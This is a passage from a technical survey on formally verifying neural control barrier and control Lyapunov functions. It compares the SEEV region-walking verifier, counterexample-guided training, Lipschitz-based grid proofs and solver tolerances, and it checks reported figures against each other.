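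The two aircraft networks in the table have the same number of neurons and similar numbers of regions, but listing the regions took 69 times longer for the network with two layers. Interval arithmetic is the likely cause. In the first layer, each neuron's input is an affine function of the state, so its interval over a box is exact. In the second layer, plain intervals can be too wide, as the earlier two-neuron example showed. They may fail to show that a neuron is always active, and each neuron left undecided doubles the number of linear programs for that box. Zhang and colleagues also expect tighter bounds to help.

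Even with exact intervals, much of the work would be wasted on candidates that match no piece of the network. Ten undecided neurons give 1,024 candidates, but ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces. Twenty neurons give more than a million candidates for at most 211 pieces.

### Walking along the boundary

*SEEV* ("Synthesis with Efficient Exact Verification") shares two authors with the 2023 paper but does not use the grid. Its program takes a forbidden state with b < 0 and a safe state with b > 0. Since b is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the line between them, so the program searches that line by bisection for a region that the boundary crosses.

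From this first region, the program moves to neighbouring regions. For each neuron, it uses a linear program to look for a state in the current region where both b and that neuron's input are zero. If there is one, the boundary reaches the neuron's kink, so the program flips that neuron in the pattern and adds the new region to a queue. Another linear program confirms that the boundary meets the new region. The search ends when the queue is empty.

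Flipping one neuron is enough because, at a typical point between two regions, only one neuron's input is zero. The diamond is an exception because ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) both switch at x₁ = 0. The walk crosses that line in two steps, through a pattern that holds only on the line. It would list 12 patterns for the diamond, only four of which are full regions.

A region in a network with 128 neurons has 128 possible flips, regardless of how many neurons an interval calculation would leave undecided. This is far fewer than an exponential number of candidates, but the total can still be large. One aircraft network had 5,778 boundary regions and therefore about 740,000 flips. The whole verification took 20.6 seconds, or 28 microseconds per flip, which is hardly long enough to solve a full linear program each time. The paper describes a shortcut that replaces the region's many inequalities with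 a box enclosing the region. This may let through some extra candidates, which take time to check but cannot cause the search to miss a real region.

The walk, like Ren and colleagues' search, follows only one connected piece of the boundary. The older grid is not limited to one piece.

### Cheap tests first

Once the list is complete, the program checks containment, then the individual regions, then the hinges, so that a bad network tends to fail before the work that takes the most computation. If the input limits are box-shaped, it tests each region with the corner formula for the best control.

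At a hinge, the verifier first runs two quick tests. If b rises in every adjoining region when u = 0, zero control is safe. If there are no input limits and some control input pushes b in the same direction in every adjoining region, a large enough value of that input is safe. The verifier needs the full nonlinear program only where both tests fail, as at the top corner of the diamond. There, b falls at a rate of 5 on each side when u = 0, and L_g b is 1 on one side and −1 on the other.

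The shortcuts seem to work well in practice. The reported time for hinges is zero on every system except the spacecraft, where it was 14.3 seconds out of 60.1 on the larger network. (Darboux and hi-ord₈ have no control, so by the theorem of Ren and colleagues their hinges need no separate test anyway.)

These times do not reflect a problem that arises in six dimensions. There, the kinks of five neurons typically meet the boundary at isolated points, each shared by 32 regions. The program builds hinges by adding one region at a time, up to a maximum size given as an input. If the maximum is below 32, the program never lists some of these points as complete hinges, and a proof has to rely on a quick test that covers all 32 regions together. Raising the maximum to 32 is impractical if the program has to go through the subsets, since 32 regions have more than four billion subsets.

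### Training for fewer regions

Each boundary region requires a round of flips, a containment check and a safety check, and it adds hinges with its neighbours. Having fewer regions therefore reduces the work at every stage, so *SEEV* adds a term to the training loss that encourages boundary states to share activation patterns.

An on-off pattern has no useful gradient, so the regulariser replaces each neuron's setting with the smooth function 1/(1 + exp(−kz)), where z is the neuron's input. The value is close to 1 for a clearly active neuron and close to 0 for a clearly inactive one. Training penalises the squared differences between each neuron's values at samples where |b| is small. With k = 4, a neuron whose input is 1 at one sample and −1 at another contributes 0.93 to the penalty for that pair. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the contribution is 0.0003. Minimising the penalty pushes the kinks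 away from the boundary.

If this succeeded completely, every boundary state would have the same pattern. The boundary would then be flat and could not enclose a bounded set. The program avoids this by sorting the samples into clusters, five in the experiments, and comparing only samples within the same cluster.

The next table compares networks trained without the regulariser to networks trained with its strongest setting. Relative coverage is the share of the safe region that the regularised network certifies, divided by the share that the unregularised network certifies.

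| System | Hidden layers | Regions without | Regions with | Relative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2 of 8 neurons | 26 | 13.3 | 1.006 |
| Aircraft | 2 of 16 | 116 | 98 | 1.055 |
| Aircraft | 4 of 8 | 40 | 13 | 0.937 |
| Aircraft | 4 of 16 | 156 | 64 | 1.038 |
| Spacecraft | 2 of 8 | 2,868 | 418 | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 4 of 8 | 6,371 | 627 | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 2 of 16 | no result | 13,930 | no result |

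The number of regions fell by 90 per cent on the four-layer spacecraft network, with no loss of coverage. The paper's text gives the starting number as 6,218, but its table lists that figure for a weakly regularised network. Simplifying the boundary of the four-layer aircraft network with eight neurons per layer reduced its coverage from 92 to about 86 per cent of the safe region.

The last row gives the best evidence for the regulariser. Without regularisation, verification timed out and training never produced a network that the program could verify. The weakest regularisation left 204,175 regions, and the strongest left about a fifteenth as many.

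More regularisation is not always better. Raising k from 4 to 8 brings the smooth function closer to a true on-off setting, and it reduced the average number of regions on a spacecraft network from 3,265 to 1,984. But only one of three training runs succeeded at k = 8, compared with all three at k = 4, because a large k can make the gradients explode. The regulariser also increased the number of regions on two of the aircraft networks at its weakest setting.

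### Did the old and new methods check the same networks?

On a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, *SEEV* reports that its own method takes 60.1 seconds and the 2023 method takes 298.7 seconds. This network has 4,918 boundary regions, which matches no entry in the regulariser experiments, so it must come from a separate training run. SEEV's method therefore takes about 12 milliseconds per region, and at that rate the network with 627 regions would take about 8 seconds.

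Five architectures appear in both papers. The 2024 columns give the region counts and run times from *SEEV*, including those from its rerun of the older method.

| System and hidden layers | Regions, 2023 | Older method, 2023 | Regions, 2024 | Older method, 2024 | New method, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, 256-256 | 402 | 322 s | 15 | 315 s | 2.5 s |
| Darboux, 512-512 | 1,150 | 620 s | 15 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
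| Aircraft, 16-16 | 467 | 21 s | 86 | 16 s | 0.41 s |
| Aircraft, 128 | 5,695 | 185 s | 5,778 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft, 8-8 | 270 | 89 s | 2,200 | 179 s | 9.8 s |

The two methods presumably ran on the same networks in 2024, since there is one region count for each network. The networks clearly changed between 2023 and 2024, and so did some of the problems. For example, the spacecraft's positions ranged up to 1.5 in 2023 and up to 5 in 2024.

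The Darboux rows are hard to explain. The number of regions fell from 1,150 to 15, yet the older method's time stayed within 2 per cent of its 2023 value, which could happen if that time depends mainly on the grid and the number of neurons. The small aircraft network gives some support for this, because its regions fell by four-fifths and the older method's time by only a quarter. But 15 is surprisingly low, because each of the 512 neurons in the first layer has its kink along a line in the plane, and the boundary would have to avoid nearly all of those lines. The network with half as many neurons per layer also has 15 regions. The regulariser cannot be responsible, since the paper lists its settings as not applicable to Darboux. Perhaps the boundary has several pieces and the walk followed only one. Running both programs on the same saved networks and comparing their lists of regions would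 settle the question.

Until someone does this, the 126-fold and 191-fold speedups on Darboux deserve less weight than the others. The other speedups are still large. The new method was ten times faster on the aircraft network with 128 neurons, which has nearly the same number of regions in both years, and between 5 and 18 times faster on the spacecraft.

The largest difference in running time is on hi-ord₈, where the new method needed at most 22.4 seconds and the older one did not finish in three hours. This shows how poorly a grid works in eight dimensions. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the system is linear and has no control, and its forbidden set as printed lies entirely outside the state space. The state space is a ball of radius 2 around the origin, while every state in the forbidden ball is at least 3.9 from the origin, so either the printed sets contain a mistake or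 containment holds trivially.

### How exact is "exact"?

The conditions on regions and hinges are exact, meaning necessary and sufficient for safety. A program that checks them is exact only if it also solves every subproblem exactly, which neither program quite does.

For nonlinear dynamics, the 2023 method is reliable only if its solver finds the global minimum of each nonlinear program. The aircraft results may therefore be unreliable, because the aircraft's dynamics contain sines and cosines. The spacecraft's dynamics are linear, so checking its individual regions requires only linear programs, and the solver might miss a global minimum only at the hinges.

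The soundness theorem in *SEEV* avoids local minima by requiring dReal for the containment, region and hinge problems. The run times therefore count as proof times only if the timed program used dReal, or an equally rigorous test, wherever the fast tests failed. The paper also calls dReal "sound and complete", which is an overstatement because only the result "unsatisfiable" is a proof. The other result, "δ-satisfiable", means that the formula has a solution once dReal loosens every condition by a small, user-chosen tolerance δ.

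Suppose δ = 0.001 and the lowest value of ḃ on some piece of the boundary is 0.0005. The piece is safe, and a search for a state with ḃ < 0 should find nothing. But some states satisfy the loosened condition, ḃ < 0.001, so dReal may return "δ-satisfiable". Reducing δ to 0.0001 would fix this case, though the search would take longer.

No tolerance is guaranteed to work if the lowest value is exactly zero. For ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and b = 1 − |x|, the best control at x = 1 gives ḃ = 0, so the certificate is valid, but dReal may fail to prove it however small δ is. Shrinking the set slightly helps here, as it did with interval bounds. With b = 0.9 − |x|, the best ḃ at the boundary is 0.1, and δ = 0.001 is small enough.

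A method that relies on dReal is therefore sound but not complete. When it rejects a network, the user should check directly whether the safety condition fails at the state dReal returns. For polynomial dynamics, Ren and colleagues point out that Z3 can decide whether the condition holds in each region without any tolerance. Z3 timed out on the Darboux networks in 2023, but there a single formula covered the entire network, whereas within one region every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive.

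The list of regions comes from linear programs rather than dReal, and the solver that Zhang and colleagues used for them works in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding could therefore lead the solver to discard a very thin region that the boundary crosses, and no later step would test that region. A fully rigorous verifier would have to confirm that the boundary misses each discarded region, using exact arithmetic or a certified bound.

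### Newer results

The 2025 experiments of Ren and colleagues went up to six dimensions and compared their method only with the 2023 algorithm. A comparison with the faster walk in *SEEV* would have been useful because listing regions was their bottleneck. Listing took about 4 seconds per region for their slowest six-dimensional network, while the whole verification of the four-layer spacecraft network took 12 milliseconds per region. The ratio of more than 300 is only a rough guide because the systems and computers differ. Part of the gap probably comes from a test that confirms the boundary crosses a region in a full-dimensional piece rather than at a corner. This test can require 52 linear programs per candidate for a network with 24 neurons.

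The two approaches look compatible. A verifier could list regions with the faster walk and, once an engineer has fixed the controller, use the test of Ren and colleagues to skip the hinges altogether. As the diamond shows, it would have to exclude the degenerate patterns from the tests, but it could do so after the walk instead of at every step.

This method does not work for smooth networks, which have no affine regions to list. Zhang and colleagues trained tanh and sigmoid networks with two layers of 32 neurons for the Darboux and aircraft problems, and the SMT solvers could not verify any of them within three hours. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm verified the ReLU versions in 15 and 273 seconds. For smooth networks, the practical alternative is to bound the condition instead of solving it exactly, as Vertovec and colleagues do.

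## Training a network until its conditions can be proved

When a verifier rejects a network, it can usually identify where the proof failed. In counterexample-guided training, the designer trains a network on sampled states, runs the verifier, adds the states it identifies to the sample, and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the network or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

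If a sound verifier accepts the final network, that proves the network is valid, however it was trained. But training may never produce a network that the verifier accepts. Each round can change b at every state, so fixing a violation at one state may create one at another. In the tent example from the first section, adding x = 0.45 to the samples removes that tent, but a narrower one can still form between 0.45 and 0.5.

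The network may also have too few neurons to represent any valid b, or no valid b may exist. For ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and admissible set |x| ≤ 2, no smooth b can pass both the containment check and the barrier check on the whole admissible set, so a loop that requires both would never succeed.

### SMT solvers in the loop

Early loops for barrier functions used SMT solvers. Zhao and colleagues (2020) encoded the conditions on a trained network as a formula for such a solver, and Peruffo and colleagues (2021) returned the solver's counterexamples to training, as Anand and Zamani (2023) describe in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*. Fossil, a tool that Abate and colleagues published in 2021, automates the loop for both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. These methods need an explicit model of the dynamics.

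They also need small networks. Wang and colleagues put the limit at around 20 neurons in one or two hidden layers. That figure is somewhat pessimistic. In 2025 tests by Vertovec and colleagues, dReal verified a network with two layers of 64 neurons in 635 seconds. But a training loop calls the verifier many times, and twelve such calls would take more than two hours.

### A loss that favours the largest safe set

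A network can provably satisfy its conditions and still certify only a tiny set. For the system ẋ = u with |u| ≤ 1 and admissible set |x| ≤ 2, the whole admissible set is control invariant, since the control can always move the state inward. Yet b = 0.1 − |x|, which certifies only 5 per cent of that set, is also a valid barrier function away from its kink at zero. With γ = 0.5, its barrier margin is 1.05 − 0.5|x|, which is at least 0.05 on the whole admissible set. A loss that only penalises violations is zero for this b, so minimising it does not favour a larger set.

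Wang and colleagues avoid this by training towards the solution of an equation. Let ρ(x) be the signed distance from x to the edge of the admissible set, positive inside and negative outside, and let q(x) be the margin by which the barrier condition holds under the best permitted control, with α(b) = γb. The equation is

0 = min{ρ(x) − b(x), q(x)}.

Both entries must be nonnegative. For the first entry, this means b ≤ ρ, so b is negative outside the admissible set. For the second, it is the barrier condition. The equation also requires at least one entry to be zero at every state, which pushes b up.

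The solution b(x) is the highest value that any control can achieve for the minimum of e^(γt)ρ(x(t)) along a trajectory starting at x. No other function h satisfying the two inequalities can be larger, because if a controller keeps ḣ ≥ −γh, then h(x) ≤ e^(γt)h(x(t)) ≤ e^(γt)ρ(x(t)) at every later time t. The solution is nonnegative exactly where some control can keep the system admissible forever, so its certified set is the largest possible.

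The training loss averages |min{ρ − b, q − λ}| over samples from the admissible part of the workspace and max{b + λ, 0} over samples from the inadmissible part, with λ = 0.05. In the example with ẋ = u, the function b = 2 − |x| certifies the whole admissible set and makes the first term zero, while b = 0.1 − |x| gives it an average of 0.5.

The small constant λ makes the network easier to verify. The exact solution has q = 0 wherever b is below ρ, and a verifier based on bounds can rarely prove a condition that holds with zero margin. Asking for q ≥ 0.05 leaves some slack but slightly shrinks the certified set, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

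The equation does not have a finite solution for every system. For ẋ = x + u, a state that starts beyond |x| = 1 moves away forever under any control, so e^(γt)ρ falls without limit. The pendulum does not have this problem. Its motor can accelerate it at 36 radians per second squared, while gravity accelerates it at no more than 14.7, so it can come back after swinging past its limit.

The control u in the loss is difficult to choose early in training because the best vertex of the input limits depends on the sign of L_g b, which is often wrong in an untrained network. Training can then get stuck, with improvements at some states causing violations at others. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network with a loss from earlier work on reinforcement learning. They simulate one short step for each vertex and choose the vertex that leads to the state the second network rates highest.

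### The pendulum experiment

The pendulum network of 36 tanh neurons still had gaps after 200 epochs on fixed data. Wang and colleagues then resumed training with their interval-bound verifier in the loop. The verifier ran every 20 epochs and accepted the network after 240 epochs.

They compared the result with three other methods. The first computes a safe value function on a grid, without a network. The second, NeuralCLBF, trains a network but does not verify it. The third uses the same loss as Wang and colleagues but replaces their verifier with an SMT solver. The last column of the table gives the share of a million test points that violate the barrier condition.

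| Method | Reason for stopping | Total time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, spacing 0.2 | Values converged | 5.3 s | 1.9% |
| Grid, spacing 0.05 | Values converged | 104 s | 0.0064% |
| NeuralCLBF | Loss converged | 585 s | 0.0013% |
| SMT solver in the loop | Reached the limit on rounds | 5,312 s | 0.77% |
| Wang and colleagues | Verifier accepted | 1,214 s | 0 |

NeuralCLBF took about half as long but provides no proof. The verifier took 16.2 seconds per run, so twelve runs over 240 epochs would account for only about 194 seconds, or 16 per cent of the total time.

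The SMT solver took about as long per check, at 14.7 seconds, but found far fewer counterexamples. Wang and colleagues report 1.34 seconds per counterexample for the SMT solver and 0.004 seconds for their own interval verifier. If these figures are the check time divided by the number of counterexamples found, the solver found about 11 per round and the interval verifier about 4,000. Many of the 4,000 may reflect loose bounds rather than real violations, but they are still useful for training because the loss pushes the margin up at any state where it is below 0.05.

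The results table reports a completed verification only for the pendulum. The network for the four-dimensional point robot is much larger, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and was trained on a million states. In the abstract of a master's thesis on the same method, *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2024) claims to certify a network for "a non-linear control-affine system". That describes the pendulum, because the robot's dynamics are linear. The robot's filter prevented collisions during reinforcement learning, but this is only a test result because no proof is reported.

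### How much of the safe region the network certifies

Wang and colleagues plot the pendulum's certified sets but give no areas. The fine grid produced the largest set, their own network's was nearly as large, and NeuralCLBF's was clearly smaller. They attribute NeuralCLBF's smaller set to the initial guess of the safe set that it requires. This guess was a disc of radius 3π/4, which covers about 42 per cent of the admissible set.

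The largest invariant set is much bigger than that disc. The motor can stop the pendulum within a few degrees at most speeds, so removing the states from which it cannot stop in time shrinks the admissible set by only about 2 per cent. A network that certified half of the admissible set would therefore be valid but would exclude nearly half of the pendulum's safe states. Papers on verified certificates should report the share certified alongside the verification time.

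*SEEV* does report coverage. Its loss discourages small sets by requiring b to be positive at samples from a region the designer already knows to be safe. For the spacecraft, networks trained without its regulariser certified about 98.6 per cent of the safe region. The forbidden region is a ball of radius 0.25 in a position range 10 units wide in each direction, or less than 0.01 per cent of the volume. If coverage measures volume, the networks rule out about 200 times as much of the state space as the specification does. Some of the excess is unavoidable because a fast spacecraft cannot stop immediately. Comparing the certified set with the largest invariant set would show how much, but computing the largest invariant set on a grid is impractical in six dimensions.

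### How much counterexamples help

*SEEV* also directly tests the use of counterexamples in training. After each epoch, its training program checks whether b has the right sign at representative samples, and runs the exact verifier only if it does. With counterexamples enabled, the program adds a state to the training data when a check fails. The experiment used three random seeds for each network and allowed at most 50 epochs.

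| System | Hidden layers | Verified without counterexamples | Verified with counterexamples | Fewest epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 of 8 neurons | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 38 |
| Darboux | 2 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| Darboux | 4 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 43 |
| Darboux | 4 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 26 |
| hi-ord₈ | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15 |
| hi-ord₈ | 2 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 19 |
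| hi-ord₈ | 4 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | none |
| hi-ord₈ | 4 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 13 |

Counterexamples raised the number of verified networks from 1 to 12 out of 24. Three seeds per network are too few to compare architectures, but the overall difference is large. Even with counterexamples, half of the runs did not produce a verified network within 50 epochs. Neither system has a control input, so the experiment does not show how much counterexamples help when training must leave a permitted control at every state.

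The weights in the loss also affect whether training produces a valid network and how quickly. On the four-layer spacecraft network, no run succeeded when the weight on misclassified samples was 1 or 10, while all three succeeded at 100 and at 200. Raising the weight on the barrier condition from 2 to 8 made one of three runs fail and delayed the first valid network from about epoch 17 to about epoch 30. *SEEV* suggests that too much weight on this condition can lock the network into a wrong shape early in training.

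### Proof from a grid and a Lipschitz constant

A second approach needs no separate verifier. It builds on the first section's argument that a margin at the grid points and a Lipschitz constant K for q together prove the condition between those points.

In n dimensions, the centre of a grid cell is the state farthest from any grid point, at a distance of d√n/2 for a grid with spacing d. If q is at least m at every grid point, the proof therefore succeeds if

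d ≤ 2m/(K√n).

With m = 0.05 and K = 10, the spacing must be at most 0.0071 in two dimensions, and about 20,000 points cover a unit square. In four dimensions the limit is 0.005, and covering a unit cube takes 1.6 billion points. In six dimensions, covering one takes about 2 × 10¹⁴.

Training can reduce the number of points by raising m or lowering K. Halving K halves the number of points along each dimension, which divides the total by 64 in six dimensions. Multiplying b by a constant does not help when α is linear, because m and K change in the same proportion.

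Anand and Zamani build this proof into training for discrete-time systems, where the state jumps from x to x⁺ at each step. They assume the designer can sample these jumps but has no equations for the dynamics. One ReLU network represents the barrier and another the controller. One term in the loss enforces a matrix inequality that limits each network's Lipschitz constant, and another penalises the barrier until its margin on the grid is large enough. If training reduces these losses to their targets, the final network needs no further proof.

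Their condition is stricter than a control barrier function's, because b may never decrease from one step to the next (they use the opposite sign for b). They tested it on a pendulum with a time step of 0.01 seconds, using a barrier network with 20 hidden neurons and a controller with five. The specification requires the pendulum to stay within 30 degrees of upright and move slower than 0.52 radians per second. Successful runs took about 15 minutes on average.

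The Lipschitz constant of the margin is

K = L_b(L_x + L_u L_g + 1) = 2 × (1.1 + 0.01 × 22 + 1) = 4.64,

where L_b limits the barrier, L_g limits the controller, and L_x and L_u limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and the control. Every state lies within 0.00016 of a grid point, so the proof needs a margin of 0.00074. Training achieved 0.00076. (The paper prints 4.2 for K, the value without the controller's term, but the proof survives the correction.)

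This grid needs about 48 million points, while the interval verifier of Wang and colleagues would need at most 1.6 million boxes for a pendulum workspace 25 times as large. The comparison is rough because the conditions proved in the two experiments differ, but a clear reason for the gap is that K depends on the fastest possible change anywhere in the domain, while interval bounds depend on the network's behaviour in each box. K also adds the fastest changes of b(x⁺) and b(x) separately, although the states are only a hundredth of a second apart and b usually changes by similar amounts at both.

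A positive margin also cannot be achieved at an equilibrium, where x⁺ equals x and b therefore cannot increase. Anand and Zamani say that this may prevent convergence in some cases, and suggest removing a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the training data. In the pendulum experiment the problem is unavoidable. The barrier has a maximum somewhere in the domain, and at the grid point nearest to it b can rise by at most 0.00032 in one step, less than half the reported margin. The experiment must therefore have excluded some states, although its description does not mention this. The exclusion is safe if b is nonnegative at every state that the system can reach in one step from the excluded neighbourhood, which should be checked separately.

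The proof also depends on L_x and L_u being correct. The experiment assumes that they are known. If they are unknown, Anand and Zamani propose estimating them from samples, but the dynamics could change faster between those samples than the samples show. An estimate that is too low would make the required margin too small, leaving the same kind of gap in the proof that the Lipschitz argument was supposed to close.

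### Continuous time needs a bound on the gradient

In continuous time, the barrier condition contains ∇b, so limiting how fast b changes is not enough to verify the condition from a grid of points. The function b = 0.001 sin(1000x) never changes faster than 1 per unit of x and never exceeds 0.001, yet its slope goes from 1 to −1 within about 0.003 units. A grid can miss this reversal and a resulting change in the sign of ḃ.

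For a closed-loop velocity F(x), the margin is q = ∇b·F + γb. Let L_b and L_F be the Lipschitz constants of b and F, let L_∇ be that of the gradient, and let M be the highest speed. Then

K = L_∇M + L_b L_F + γL_b

is a valid constant for q. With L_∇ = 5, M = 10, L_b = 2, L_F = 3 and γ = 0.5, K is 57, of which the gradient term contributes 50. A margin of 0.05 then requires a spacing of 0.0012 in two dimensions. A ReLU network has no finite L_∇ because its gradient jumps at the kinks, so this argument needs a smooth network.

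*Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (Tayal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains networks with such bounds for systems subject to random noise. Noise of strength σ adds the term ½ tr(σᵀ∇²b σ) to the expected rate of change of b, so the method also limits how fast this second-derivative term can vary. The paper tests the method on a pendulum and on a vehicle avoiding obstacles, and reports larger safe regions than an earlier neural method.

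The proof shows that the inequality holds at every state, but in a system with noise this does not make the set invariant in the usual sense. If the noise has constant strength and can push the state across the boundary, a trajectory that starts on the boundary crosses it almost immediately under any bounded control. The inequality limits the average behaviour of the barrier function b, so any guarantee for individual trajectories has to be probabilistic.

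### Solving for the certificate under hard constraints

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) also uses sampled transitions of a discrete-time system, but replaces gradient training with constrained optimisation. It divides the state space into simplices whose corners are the sampled states. The optimisation chooses the value of b at each corner, and b is affine within each simplex. Every such function is also a ReLU network, so the result is still a neural CBF.

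With signs reversed to match b ≥ 0 for safe states, the constraint at each corner x of simplex i is

b(x⁺) > γᵢb(x) + GLcᵢ,

where G limits the gradient of b, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, cᵢ is the size of the simplex, and γᵢ ≥ 0 is a number that the optimiser chooses separately for each simplex. Inside the certified set it can choose γᵢ = 0, so the next state only has to be safe with some margin. An equilibrium where b = 0.5 passes easily if the correction GLcᵢ is 0.01, whereas the condition of Anand and Zamani fails there. Outside the certified set, a large γᵢ makes the right-hand side very negative, so the constraint does not demand a recovery that the system may be unable to make.

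The correction depends on the size of each simplex, so the designer can sample densely where the constraint is tight and sparsely elsewhere. The size cᵢ includes differences in both state and control between the corners, so abrupt changes of control require smaller simplices. Strong and colleagues solve the resulting nonconvex problem as a sequence of convex ones, which converges to a local optimum, and add samples to enlarge the certified set. Any solution that meets the constraints is already a proof, provided the Lipschitz constant is correct.

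Their demonstrations are two-dimensional, and higher dimensions would be much harder. A standard way of dividing a cube into simplices produces two triangles for a square but 720 simplices for a six-dimensional cube, before any refinement.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides the state space into segments and uses random samples and Lipschitz constants to certify each segment at a chosen confidence level. The required number of samples still grows exponentially with the state dimension, and the overall confidence falls as the number of segments rises. If each of 100 segments is certified with 99.9 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence for the whole region is about 90 per cent.

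## The Lyapunov condition and the difficulty at the origin

A valid barrier function can keep a pendulum from falling over, but it does not bring the pendulum upright. A control Lyapunov function does. Put the target at the origin, and suppose that the system can rest there with u = 0. On a region D around the origin, V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in D,
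- at every nonzero state in D, some permitted control makes V fall:

inf over u in U of [L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)u] < 0.

The barrier condition lets b fall at a limited rate, so the state may move around or stop anywhere in the certified set. The Lyapunov condition requires progress towards the origin from every other state. V therefore cannot have a stationary point in D away from the origin, because a zero gradient makes V̇ zero for every control.

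For box-shaped input limits, the best control again lies at a corner. With ẋ = x + u, |u| ≤ 1 and V = x², the derivative of V is 2x(x + u), and its minimum over the permitted controls is 2x² − 2|x|. This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, where the input can overcome the drift.

### From V to a controller

Artstein proved that a system with a control Lyapunov function has a stabilising feedback law that is smooth away from the origin. Sontag later gave a formula for one. As Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, present it, let a = L_f V and d = L_g V. Then

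u = −(a + √(a² + ‖d‖⁴)) dᵀ/‖d‖² where d ≠ 0, and u = 0 where d = 0.

Substituting this control gives V̇ = −√(a² + ‖d‖⁴). In the example, the formula gives u = −(1 + √5)x, or about −3.24x, and the closed loop is ẋ ≈ −2.24x.

The formula assumes unlimited controls, and here its output exceeds what the motor can supply once |x| exceeds 0.31. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) uses related formulas that keep either the size of the control vector or each input within a limit.

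For the controller to be continuous at the origin, we need an extra assumption called the small control property, which holds when controls close to zero are enough to make V fall near the origin. The system ẋ = x + x²u with V = x² lacks this property. The derivative of V is 2x²(1 + xu), so u must be below −100 at x = 0.01 and below −1,000 at x = 0.001 to make V fall. V satisfies all three conditions if u is unlimited, but no controller that makes V fall is continuous at the origin.

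### Discrete time

For a system that jumps from x to x⁺ = F(x, u) at each step, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, replace the derivative with a difference. At every nonzero state, some control must satisfy

V(F(x, u)) − V(x) < 0.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) requires V to shrink by at least a fraction κ at each step, V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). With κ = 0.1, V drops below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. Neither condition contains a gradient, so the points where a ReLU network is not differentiable cause no problem.

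The corner formula no longer works because V(x⁺) is generally not linear in u. For example, if x⁺ = x + 0.1u with |u| ≤ 1 and V = x², then at x = 0.05 the corner u = −1 overshoots to −0.05 and leaves V unchanged, whereas u = −0.5 reaches the origin. Both papers avoid searching for a control by training a controller network alongside V and verifying the closed loop.

### The states that the inequality certifies

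Suppose a verifier has proved that V = x₁² + 4x₂² falls everywhere in the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 1. A state that starts in the square may still leave it and never reach the origin. For example, V is 4.05 at (0.9, 0.9) and 3.25 at (1.5, 0.5), so the state can move from the first point to the second while V falls. The second point is outside the square, where V may rise.

The lowest value of V on the edge of the square is 1, at (±1, 0). A trajectory that starts inside the square with V < 1 cannot reach the edge, because V would have to rise first, so it stays in the square and converges. The proof therefore certifies each sublevel set V ≤ c with c < 1 as an inner estimate of the region of attraction. Each of these sets is an ellipse covering at most 39 per cent of the square. For ẋ = x + u, the same rule certifies every interval V ≤ c with c < 1.

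In discrete time the state can also jump over the edge of the verified region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli surround the region with a band wide enough to contain any state that leaves it in one step, and choose c below the minimum of V on that band. They state as a proposition that the whole sublevel set then lies in the verified region. This doesn't follow for an arbitrary network, since V could dip below c again beyond the band. Their algorithm avoids this problem by keeping only the states inside the verified region.

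Yang and colleagues certify the part of the verified box B where V < ρ, provided that the next state from every point of that part is still in B. The full sublevel set need not fit inside B. Their example is x⁺ = x + 0.1u in the plane with u = −x and V = |x|². Each step multiplies the state by 0.9, so the square [−1, 1]² is invariant and V falls throughout it. The older rule, which requires the full sublevel set to fit inside the box, certifies only the unit disc, which covers 79 per cent of the square.

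At each state in B, the verifier has to prove that either V ≥ ρ, or V falls at the required rate and the next state stays in B. Earlier methods tried to prove descent over the whole box, including states they could not certify anyway, which made verification harder for no benefit.

### No box containing the origin can pass

Away from the origin, interval bounds work well on the Lyapunov condition. On the box [0.1, 0.2] with u = −1, the gradient 2x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the velocity x − 1 lies between −0.9 and −0.8. Their product is at most −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 (the true maximum is −0.18), so V decreases throughout the box.

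The next box towards the origin, [0.05, 0.1], also passes, with a bound of −0.09, and so does [0.025, 0.05]. But each box in this sequence stops short of zero, so the verifier would need infinitely many of them. Since V̇ = 0 at the origin, any sound upper bound on V̇ over a box containing the origin is at least zero, however tight the bound or small the box. No verifier can therefore prove V̇ < 0 throughout such a box.

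The tolerance δ of the SMT solver dReal causes the same problem. With δ = 0.001, a search for states with V̇ ≥ 0 may return any state with V̇ ≥ −0.001. Under the best control in the example, these include every point within about 0.0005 of the origin. Under the smooth controller u = −2x, V̇ is −2x², which is much flatter near zero, so the false counterexamples extend to 0.022 from the origin. Liu and colleagues call such counterexamples inevitable.

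### Leaving out a small ball

The simplest remedy is to prove descent everywhere except in a small ball around the origin. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) does this when it uses dReal, and describes it as common practice. (It does not need to with Z3, which has no such tolerance.)

The resulting proof is weaker than it may look. Consider the closed-loop system

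ẋ = 0.0001x − x³, with V = x².

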